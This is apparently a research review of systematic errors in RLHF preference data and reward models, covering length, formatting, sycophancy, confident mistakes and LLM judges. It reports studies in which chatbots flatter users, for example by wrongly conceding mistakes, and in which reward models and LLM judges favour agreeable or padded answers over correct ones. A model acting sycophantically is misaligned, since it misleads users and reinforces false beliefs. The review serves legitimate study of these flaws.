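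Real datasets contain a mixture of errors. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public preference data. On about a quarter of the training pairs, the models on average scored the rejected response higher, although all ten had been trained on the opposite label. To check the labels, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge a separate set of pairs. GPT-4's judgments matched the human label on 96% of the 500 pairs where the models' scores most strongly supported that label, but on only 16% of the 500 where the scores most strongly contradicted it. Reward models trained only on the most doubtful fifth of the data did worse than chance, and reversing those labels improved the models' performance.

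These results support the argument from scale, because they show the bulk of the data overriding individual bad labels. They don't show that the bad labels were systematic, since selecting labels that contradict the models' predictions would also collect random errors. The data can also only override errors that are in the minority. If most labellers overrate long answers, the models' predictions will contradict the labels of the few people who correctly chose the short one, and reversing those labels would make the bias worse. GPT-4 might not detect the problem, because LLM judges have a documented preference for length too.

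A reward model with more capacity can also learn mistakes more easily. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models tend to memorise erroneous patterns in noisy data. It adds that labellers disagree most on complex or ambiguous prompts, so real errors are not spread evenly, though most simulations assume they are.

### What improves with scale

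In early scaling studies, the usual measure of a reward model was how well it predicted labellers' choices. On that measure, copying a shared bias counts as skill. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted this formula to its helpfulness data:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data adds at most 3.5 percentage points, and a reward model ten times as large adds at most 1.6.

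The *WorldPM* experiments are more informative, because Wang and colleagues tested their models, which had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, on several kinds of task. On adversarial tests, which include answers with inserted factual errors and well-written answers that miss the question, models of every size improved steadily with more data. On objective tests, which use mathematics, code or multiple-choice questions with checkable answers, the smallest model did not improve but the largest kept improving. On subjective tests, which measure agreement with the preferences of people or of GPT-4, more data brought no lasting improvement at any size.

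The team suspects that the subjective tests are partly to blame, because their labels tend to go to longer, more formatted answers, while the reward models' scores came to depend less on style. When the researchers adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but more training data still didn't help. Style also can't explain the flat results on HelpSteer2, a set labelled by trained annotators, because adjusting for it made almost no difference there, and the team leaves the question open.

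Their analysis of length shows most clearly what scale can fix. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs when voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they preferred the shorter one. With more data, the first figure stayed stable and the second gradually rose. The correlation between length and the model's choices also tended to fall as data and model size increased, but it stayed higher than the correlation between length and the voters' choices.

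So the reward models had exaggerated the voters' preference for length, and scale reduced the exaggeration. But training doesn't push the correlation with length below the voters' own level, because that would make the model worse at predicting votes. If part of the voters' preference is a mistake, that part will remain.

Who supplies the labels can matter more than how many there are. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites. Its RewardBench score was 84% with votes from Stack Exchange, 77% with Reddit and 69% with Quora.

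Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, reached a similar conclusion with a pool of 40 million preference comparisons from public datasets. In tests on an early version of the pool, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve their initial reward model. When they filtered the data first, performance kept rising as they added more. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 filtered comparisons beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. But the 12 million unchecked comparisons did not come from human labellers, so this is mainly evidence about errors in automatic labels.

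A smaller experiment in the same paper did involve people. Labellers who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, which is smaller than the 0.6-point difference between the batches of data the team compared. Labellers who also had guidelines for each pair, and had to check facts with a search engine and test code by running it, raised the score by 3.2 points. The larger improvement came from helping labellers avoid mistakes, and averaging more of their unaided judgments would not have done that.

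Model size also helped. RM-Bench, another public test, includes a hard condition in which the worse response has the more attractive style. Within the Skywork series, accuracy in this condition rose from 55% with 0.6 billion parameters to 70% with 8 billion, for reward models both built on Qwen3 language models. But an older reward model with 340 billion parameters scored only 56%, about the same as the smallest Skywork model. Size seems to help most when the labels are already good. Some of the benefit may come from what larger models learned in pretraining.

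### Are larger models more sycophantic?

Early evidence suggested that scale could make sycophancy worse. Perez and colleagues (2022) reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's views back to them.

Recent reward models don't follow that pattern. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions with known answers. For each reward model, they kept only the questions it got right when the user expressed no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The Skywork reward model with 0.6 billion parameters favored the user's wrong answer 43% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter version, built on the same family of language models, did so 24% of the time. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and each reward model faced a somewhat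 different set of questions. These results also don't directly contradict those of Perez and colleagues, who studied language models rather than reward models.

Training seems to matter at least as much as size. Fein and colleagues also compared two reward models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Skywork version agreed with the user's wrong answer 31% of the time, and the Allen Institute for AI's version 58% of the time. That 27-point gap is larger than the 19-point gap between the two sizes of Qwen-based model.

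## Which systematic errors do labellers make, and what makes them errors?

Labellers tend to choose responses that are well formatted, confident and agreeable, and they often choose the longer of two responses. Most of these preferences are modest when averaged over a whole dataset, but some are large in particular situations. Not all of them are errors. A labeller who picks a false answer because it sounds authoritative has made a mistake, but one who picks bullet points over paragraphs may just like bullet points. Both choices look the same in the preference data, so calling a preference a bias requires a standard from outside that data.

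### Length and formatting

A preference for longer answers is probably the best-known bias in preference data, but it is hard to tell how much of that preference is bias. The longer answers that won more votes on Stack Exchange, for example, may also have been more complete.

Suppose completeness is worth 1 point and labellers, with a β of 1, don't care about length. The longer answer is more complete in 60% of pairs, the shorter one is more complete in 10%, and the rest are tied. The longer answer then wins 62% of comparisons. Now suppose all the answers are equally complete, but labellers add half a point for length. The longer answer again wins 62%, so the win rate alone can't show whether labellers are biased. A researcher would have to find pairs of equally complete answers and check whether the longer one still wins more than half the time, so someone other than the labellers has to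 judge completeness.

Formatting is easier to isolate, because two responses of the same length can have different layouts. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) estimated how features of a response affect its chance of winning when the difference in word count is held constant. On Chatbot Arena, an open website where users vote on pairs of answers from different models, headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. If long answers use lists and headings more often, some of the apparent preference for length is a preference for layout.

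### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of sycophancy in preference data. The team first tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. All five chatbots had been trained on human feedback, so the team looked for a cause in the labels.

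They took 15,000 preference comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which response had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user. A regression then predicted the labeller's choice:

P(A chosen over B) = logistic(Σ wᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is +1 if A has more of feature i, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight wᵢ measures how much the feature matters when the other features are equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about 72%).

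No single feature changed the win rate by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped a response to win. Raising the win rate from 50% to 56% takes a bonus of about 0.24 points on the Bradley-Terry scale with β = 1, which would make an agreeable response score higher than a better one only if the better one led by less than that.

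The regression doesn't show that labellers reward agreement with mistakes. GPT-4 judged which response agreed better with the "preferences, biases, and beliefs explicitly stated by the human". Giving a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe would count as agreement, and so would confirming a true belief.

Sharma and colleagues tested labellers' mistakes more directly with 266 misconceptions, ranging from "climate change is a hoax" to "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". For each one, they paired a response that corrected the user and explained why with one that argued for the misconception. To produce the false responses, they instructed a language model to deceive and used a reward model to pick the most appealing of 4,096 drafts. Five labellers judged each pair without looking anything up, making 1,330 comparisons in all. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions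 (those that Claude 2 rated more likely to be true).

This experiment measures how easily labellers can be fooled, not how much they enjoy agreement, because the labellers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves. The test was deliberately hard, so it doesn't show how often ordinary labelling goes wrong. But it suggests that collecting more judgments from people who can't check the facts won't solve the problem for difficult topics.

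The reward model used to train Claude 2 was itself trained partly on human judgments, including the HH-RLHF data. It scored the false argument above a bare contradiction, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. It usually scored a full correction above the false argument, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false argument higher 45% of the time.

A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separates justified from unjustified agreement. In 41,783 interactions, an LLM judge assessed whether the user's claim was valid and rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. For each dataset, the team then subtracted the share of pairs in which the chosen response was the less agreeable one from the share in which it was the more agreeable one. The table gives this difference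 in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable. Among the rest, labellers preferred the more agreeable response 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. These figures are of the same order as the effect Sharma and colleagues found.

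Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that the results weaken the simple account that labellers teach models to flatter, because much of the preference for agreement appears where the user is right. They also report that Cheng and colleagues (2026) found more "social sycophancy" in chosen responses than in rejected ones in four datasets, though the difference was small but significant.

The Chatbot Arena figure of +23.4 is harder to dismiss. Its voters judge answers in their own conversations, whereas the HH-RLHF crowdworkers had to imagine that they had written the request. People may be more attached to their own side of a quarrel than to a side they only imagine taking. The results by stakes fit this explanation. As the stakes rose from low to high, the overall gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

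Two cautions apply to these comparisons. In a check on 299 responses, the LLM judge was stricter than people, flagging every response that most of the human checkers considered inappropriately agreeable, plus 24 others. Also, two of the study's authors helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best.

### Confident mistakes

A reward model can overvalue whatever labellers notice most easily, as the example of the polite but wrong response showed. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured which errors people notice. One group of labellers checked 900 texts for ten types of error, and a separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models.

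The team then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misreporting the information in the prompt lowered it much less. Factual errors take more effort to notice than refusals, which are obvious, and the labellers agreed with one another less about factual errors than about refusals.

These estimates still relied on labellers to find the errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues therefore told the language models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, without showing the labellers these instructions. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The labellers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive texts.

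The cautious texts are the most telling case. The labellers reported more factual errors in them than in texts written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The labellers' judgment had moved in the wrong direction. (This comparison leaves out responses that refused to answer, which cautious instructions made much more common.)

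Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), but this is weaker evidence than the error counts, because better answers may come across as more assertive. For the error counts, labellers had to judge whether a text was factually wrong, which isn't a matter of taste. The weakness of these counts is that the researchers served as the experts in their own study and knew what they hoped to find.

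This study can't show whether the same reasoning applies to fluent writing, because fewer than 1% of the texts had grammar or spelling errors, too few to measure their effect. It did find that one bad impression can affect other judgments. Labellers sometimes saw an answer that the model had written to a different prompt. They rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although its truth didn't depend on the prompt.

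By the researchers' count, texts in complicated language contained fewer factual errors than simple ones, but labellers estimated about the same number in both. So a superficial feature can be a useful clue to quality that labellers fail to use.

### Preferences nobody listed in advance

Sharma et al. and Hosking et al. each started with a list of features to test. Movva et al. wanted to find preferences that no researcher had thought to look for, so they used a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to generate the features.

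An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its content. Subtracting response B's numbers from response A's gives a description of how the two differ. The sparse autoencoder compresses this description into 32 values, only about four of which are non-zero for a typical pair, and is trained to reconstruct the description from them. Because so few values are non-zero for each pair, each value tends to represent a single recurring difference, such as the use of emojis.

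A language model then reads five pairs with large values of a feature and writes a short description of what sets the responses apart. To test the description, another language model applies it to 300 further pairs. The team keeps the feature only if these judgments correlate with its values. The last step is a regression on the labellers' choices:

P(A chosen over B) = logistic(a + wz + cℓ)

where z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and the regression estimates a, w and c. A positive w means that labellers tend to choose the response with more of the feature when length is equal.

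The team applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The features captured 67% of the improvement over guessing that a conventional reward model achieved. Some labellers in Community Alignment had explained their choices, and 60% of their explanations matched at least one of the features active for the pair being compared, against 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

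The largest effect on Chatbot Arena was a dislike of refusals. Response A's win rate was 31 percentage points lower when A refused than when B did, which implies that a refusal wins about 35% of the time. In the clearest examples, one response correctly declined a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers, by contrast, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's win rate by 14 points.

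Labellers' preferences about many other features differ between datasets. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Labellers on Chatbot Arena favour an informal tone, while those in PRISM dislike it more than any other feature. Developers often train a reward model on a mixture of datasets, which gives it contradictory signals about such features.

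Some preferences are reasonable in the data but risky for a reward model to learn. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. About three quarters of the labellers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the drop. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The labellers were right to mark it down, but a reward model could learn to penalise it even where it matters. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty lowered the win rate by 14 points. That makes sense when a useful answer was possible, but a reward model might learn to penalise all uncertainty.

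The method finds correlations, so it can't prove that a feature caused the labellers' choices, but a reward model can learn the correlation either way. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs with the strongest refusal feature raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 9% to 46%, where guessing would give 25%. Its performance on other tests did not suffer.

### The labeller's passing state

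All these studies treat a labeller's preferences as fairly stable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that these preferences also depend on the labeller's state while working. Someone who has spent weeks reading distressing material may start to favour warm, validating replies. The paper offers five predictions and a plan for a pilot audit, but no data.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the hypothesis is that a labeller's scores for the replies depend on the labeller's state, and the preference data mix choices made in different states. Suppose rested labellers choose a measured reply over an effusive one 60% of the time, and strained labellers do so 35% of the time. If a fifth of the labels come from strained labellers, the measured reply still wins 55% of comparisons. If half of them do, it wins only 47.5%, and the fitted model gives the effusive reply the higher score.

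If a company's working conditions kept changing labellers' states in the same direction, the effects would not average out, as with other shared biases, and agreement between labellers would not reveal the problem.

Most public evidence of strain concerns people who moderate harmful content or label it for safety. There is much less about people who compare chatbot answers, though the same contractors may employ both groups. Public datasets often contain timestamps, but they rarely record workload, breaks or what the labeller had just read. This bias is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it affects reward models.

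### What makes a preference an error?

Truth is the clearest standard for deciding whether a labeller made an error. Georgia does not produce the most peaches in the United States, so a labeller who chose the response arguing that it does was wrong, however convincing she found it. But truth can't be used to decide whether a response should be warm, brief or full of lists. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers and still found strong preferences in every dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put claims based on faith or values in a separate category instead of calling them true or false, and did the same for personal experiences that nobody else can verify.

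Expert judgment covers more cases. A doctor can notice that an answer contains no false statements but leaves out an important warning. Experts can also judge whether a longer answer is more complete or merely padded. But experts disagree too. In a 299-item check, three of the researchers in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study judged whether responses were inappropriately agreeable. Even after they discussed the conflicting cases, one flagged 46% of the responses and another 37%. An expert may also know the subject without knowing what a particular user needed. For example, a user who only wants to know whether a shop is open has little use for a complete answer.

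Another possible standard is what the labeller would choose on reflection, with enough time and the relevant facts. Its advantage is that it relies on her own values. Many people who get the Linda problem wrong would presumably change their answer once someone explained it, so their original answer counts as an error by this standard. A labeller who likes bullet points would probably still like them after thinking about it, so her preference would not count as one. The standard also fits the Skywork experiment, in which labellers did better with guidelines and tools for checking.

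But what people conclude on reflection depends on what they read. The persuasive falsehoods in Sharma and colleagues' experiment also gave people reasons to reconsider, and sometimes led them to the wrong answer. We would need to specify which information and arguments make for good reflection, and we would have to fall back on truth and expert judgment to do so.

The labeller's reflective choice may still be bad for the user. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to stop speaking to his sister, and it tells him he was. He still likes the answer the next morning, but a year later he regrets the lost time. Judged by his later welfare, the agreeable answer was the worse one, although neither he nor a labeller would have marked it down at the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a warning from other work by Cheng and colleagues that sycophancy can reinforce false or harmful beliefs.

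The user's later welfare arguably matters most, but it is the least practical of these standards. A labeller makes a comparison in minutes and usually never meets the user. Even a developer who followed users for a year would struggle to separate the effect of one answer from the effects of everything else in their lives.

Votes against refusals on Chatbot Arena, which Movva and colleagues call misaligned, are hard to count as errors by any of these standards. A voter who asked for toxic content and preferred the model that supplied it may have fully understood both responses and got what he wanted. The objection is that such content can hurt other people. That is a conflict between his interests and theirs, so a more accurate model of his irrationality would not resolve it.

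### Why choices can't separate a bias from a taste

We might hope to avoid the choice of a standard by collecting more data and inferring the bias from it. The algebra rules this out. Let r be what a response is really worth to the labeller and b the amount by which she misjudges it. With β = 1, her choice between A and B depends only on

(r(A) + b(A)) − (r(B) + b(B))

If we add any amount to r, the value the labeller places on a response, and subtract the same amount from b, her systematic error, the sum stays the same and so does every prediction about her choices. The labeller who gives long responses an extra 1.5 points may place no value on length and overrate them by 1.5, she may value length at 1.5 points and make no systematic error, or she may value it at 3 points and underrate it by 1.5. All three explanations fit her choices equally well, however many pairs she labels.

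Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). We observe what a person does and want to separate what she wants from how well she pursues it. But the same behaviour could come from a perfectly rational person who wants exactly what she gets, from someone who wants the opposite and fails every time, or from someone who wants nothing and acts out of habit.

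They argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits doesn't reliably pick out the right one, because the absurd explanations can be just as simple as the sensible one. In our example, "she likes long answers" is simpler than "she likes good answers and mistakes length for quality", yet the second may be true. We therefore have to assume something about what she wants or when she is reliable, because we can't infer it from her choices.

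A modest assumption can be enough to identify an error. Suppose labellers choose a padded answer 62% of the time when they have one minute, but 45% when they have ten minutes and can look things up. If we assume that their values stay the same and that they judge better with more time, at least part of their preference for the padded answer was an error. The choices alone show only that extra time makes a difference, not which choice was better. We would trust the slow judgment about medical advice, but we might trust the fast one about jokes.

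Developers can avoid part of the problem by asking labellers whether a response contains a factual error instead of which response they prefer, because only the first question has a wrong answer. That is why Hosking and colleagues could show that labellers were mistaken about assertive texts and didn't just prefer them. The method works only for qualities that someone can check independently.

### The charge of paternalism

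Anyone who calls a preference a bias claims to know better than the person who has it. Those who claim this are often researchers at AI companies and universities, who could easily mistake their own tastes for standards. It would be arrogant of them to correct labellers for liking lists, informality or kind words.

Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the labellers in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, although the average labeller strongly prefers lists. Neither group is wrong, and a reward model that favours lists for everyone imposes one group's taste on the other. A user who wants comfort after a bad day isn't mistaken either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count supportive language as inappropriate agreement only if it endorses a claim that needs correcting or doesn't challenge such a claim enough. For moral claims, though, they use a language model to judge whether the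 user was right, and the user could reasonably dispute that judgement.

The charge is weaker when the labeller and the user are different people, as they usually are. Deferring to a hurried contractor's choice doesn't respect the wishes of the person who will read the answer. Correcting the choice may even serve the contractor's own purpose. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers had to choose the more helpful response, so a worker who picked a false answer because she thought it was true failed at what she was trying to do.

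Chatbot Arena is the harder case because its voters are users. Some may knowingly prefer to hear that they were right in a quarrel, and it is not obvious that a developer should overrule them about their own conversations. But a reward model trained on their votes can apply the same preference to someone who describes a quarrel to find out whether she was wrong.

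## Do reward models copy labellers' errors or add their own?

Reward models copy labellers' errors and add their own. In the most direct comparison so far, people liked lists about as much as reward models did, but they disliked padding and jargon, which the reward models favoured or tolerated. It is harder to say how much of this came from human labellers, because people directly supplied fewer than a tenth of the labels used to train those reward models.

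### Two routes to a biased score

If labellers overrate lists, a reward model can learn to favour lists from their choices. This is rationality misspecification, because the developer assumed that the labellers' errors in judging quality were random.

But a reward model can also learn to score lists highly when labellers care only about quality. Suppose the answers with lists in the training data were usually better. If quality is hard for the model to detect and lists are easy, it will use lists as a proxy for quality. The labellers have made no systematic error, so a more accurate model of how they choose wouldn't help.

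A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose answers with lists are better by m points on average, and quality otherwise varies with variance σ². The reward model gets only a rough impression of an answer's quality, with an error variance of τ². If both follow bell curves, then between two answers that make the same impression, the reward model's best guess favours the one with the list by

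m × τ²/(σ² + τ²)

If m, σ² and τ² are all 1, the list gets a bonus of half a point. If a reward model judges quality more accurately, so that τ² falls to 1/9, the bonus is only 0.1 points. This may be why the exaggerated preference for length in the *WorldPM* experiments shrank with scale. If labellers also overrate lists by b points, b is added to the list's bonus, and you can't tell from the scores alone how much of the total came from the labellers.

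### How counterfactual pairs separate the routes

Researchers can write the same answer with and without a list, then have both people and the reward model rate this counterfactual pair. The two versions are equally good, so people who care only about quality have no reason to prefer either. People who overrate lists will favour the list version by some amount b, while the reward model will score it higher by its whole bonus for lists. If these people resemble the labellers, any amount by which the bonus exceeds b is the reward model's own error.

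A reward model can favour a feature more often than people do without having added any bias, though, because people vary in their choices and a reward model doesn't. Suppose people choose the list 60% of the time on each of 100 pairs. A reward model that had learned their preference perfectly would score the list higher on all 100. But if a reward model usually favours a feature that most people reject, it can't have copied that preference from people like them.

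### What people and reward models preferred

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran this test on five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 queries for each feature. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Those for sycophancy expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and those for vagueness were mostly research questions about language technology.

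OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each query to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared these two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the team used the majority judgment. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features, but the researchers judged the pairs for vagueness themselves because the questions required expertise. The team then scored the same pairs with four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

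The reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

The results behind these averages differ widely between features. The strongest preference in the study was for the structured version, and people shared it. They chose that version about as often as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs.

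Length is different. People chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time. A reward model that had learned their preference would have favoured it even less often, but the actual rate was 60.1%. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so the extra words were padding. This is consistent with the evidence that voters often choose longer answers, because those answers may be more complete.

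People chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, and the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. The models' rate is about what we would expect if they ignored jargon. They disagreed with people on more than half of these pairs, but people and models choosing independently at these rates would still disagree on about 49%. So the reward models seem to have missed people's dislike of jargon rather than acquired a liking for it.

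The reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time and again disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. This looks like a clear error for questions that call for detail. But the human judgments came from the researchers, who knew what the study was about.

The reward models favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did, roughly half the time. They disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs, but much of that is probably noise in the human judgments. The agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report imply that all three people agreed on only 22% of the sycophancy pairs with a clear majority, and on 16% of the length pairs. Three people choosing at random between two answers would all agree 25% of the time, or somewhat less often if they could also call a tie, as these people could. The overall human preference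 is more reliable than the majority's choice on any single pair, because random errors partly cancel out across pairs.

### Who labelled the training data?

All four reward models learned from Skywork, a public collection of preference comparisons. To find out where the biases came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it had won 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon. They describe these as human annotators' choices and suggest that reward models may amplify slight skews in such data.

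But people made few of these choices. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of the 81,973 pairs in the collection's first version, most of which were labelled by a reward model called ArmoRM. The list gives "Human" as the annotator for one safety dataset, WildGuardMix, but the Skywork team made those pairs with a rule, preferring refusals of harmful requests and compliance with harmless ones. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced that dataset, reports that GPT-4 checked which responses were refusals and which prompts were harmful, and that people audited a sample of 500 items.

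| Part of the collection | Pairs | Share | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM's scores |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | A rule, applied mostly to GPT-4's labels |

The four reward models used a second version with about 77,000 pairs. The Skywork team had removed about 5,000 Magpie pairs whose prompts overlapped with a public test, and the human share was still only about 9%.

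The 65.5% figure therefore mainly reflects ArmoRM's preferences. ArmoRM had quirks of its own, and Liu and colleagues noticed that it often rated answers from a language model with 8 billion parameters above those from models with 70 billion. They lowered some scores by hand before selecting pairs. Nearly two thirds of the Magpie pairs they selected were about mathematics or coding, where a structured answer may well be the better one. Human taste may also have influenced the data through the judgments ArmoRM learned from. The 65.5% could reflect any mixture of these causes.

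This problem undermines the claim that reward models amplified a bias of human labellers, but not the comparison between people and reward models, which doesn't depend on who labelled the training data. The study shows that reward models can favour features that people don't, and that the labels they were trained on favoured structure and, slightly, jargon. Further training on pairs in which the response with a given feature always lost made the reward models favour that feature less, so the data have some influence, whoever supplied the labels.

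The *WorldPM* experiments provide better evidence that reward models exaggerate human preferences, because human readers of Stack Exchange cast the votes. But the study had no counterfactual pairs, so it can't show how much of the voters' own preference for length was an error.

### When a language model does the labelling

Developers increasingly use LLM judges because they are cheaper than people. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges on their counterfactual pairs. These models chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Their preferences on length and vagueness also differed widely from people's.

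These LLM judges seem to favour agreement more than people do, which would explain the gap on sycophancy. Part of the gap could instead come from consistency. People might have a very slight preference for agreeable answers that 85 noisy majority votes don't reveal, while a judge that applied the same preference every time would choose the agreeable answer far more often. This seems less likely because the reward models are just as consistent, and they chose the agreeable version only about half the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites several studies which found that LLM judges and people also respond differently to length.

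A developer who replaces labellers with an LLM judge therefore gets different biases, and sometimes stronger ones. Written instructions may not prevent this. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma used Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, as a guide when choosing between responses. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. No labeller made those choices, although human preferences could have influenced Gemma during its training.

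### Biases in newer reward models

The reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study were trained on data released in 2024. Fein and colleagues tested four newer models that were close to the best available, and an older one built on the DeBERTa language model. The test questions had known answers, so the researchers judged the models against the truth instead of human preference.

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues wrote three answers to each of a set of school maths problems: a correct one of about 170 words, a padded version of it of nearly 480 words, and an incorrect one of about 180 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it is padded. The DeBERTa model couldn't tell the short correct answer from the incorrect one, but it usually preferred the padded answer to the incorrect one. Several newer reward models had the opposite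 bias and were more likely to prefer the incorrect answer when the correct one was padded. The researchers attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

All five reward models penalised uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, the models also gave a higher score to the one without the hedge. Labellers may be partly responsible, since the HH-RLHF crowdworkers marked down expressions of uncertainty too.

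The older model was also the most sycophantic, agreeing with the user's wrong suggestion 63% of the time. A reward model can avoid this error by ignoring all suggestions, so Fein and colleagues also tested correct ones. The Allen Institute for AI's reward model agreed with correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and with wrong ones 58% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen distinguished them much better, agreeing with 96% of correct suggestions and 24% of wrong ones.

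Other biases are harder to attribute to labellers. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer to a different place in a list of options, the reward models' accuracy changed by 2% to 28%. Labellers' habit of choosing whichever response appears first doesn't explain this, because a reward model scores each response separately. Scores also correlated slightly with how typical a response was of a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4. A reward model could acquire this bias if one language model's answers were chosen more often in the training data, even if no labeller cared about their style.

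### Small preferences and real differences in quality

Comparing two equally good answers reveals even a tiny preference, but a developer also needs to know how often a bias leads a model to choose the worse answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure this in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. They started with pairs in which people had preferred one response, then had a language model remove a feature from the better response and add it to the worse one. A second language model discarded pairs in which the rewriting seemed to have changed which response was better. The table shows the percentage of each judge's initially correct choices that became wrong after the rewriting. The last column also includes biases that have no column of their own, such as those towards confident claims, and it covers more kinds of bias for LLM judges than for reward models.

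| Judge | Length | Formatting | Sycophancy | All biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8 billion) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (Llama, 8 billion) | 22.2 | 46.8 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Allen Institute for AI (Llama, 8 billion) | 38.2 | 35.2 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (LLM judge) | 11.2 | 22.1 | 8.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (LLM judge) | 66.0 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 35.2 |

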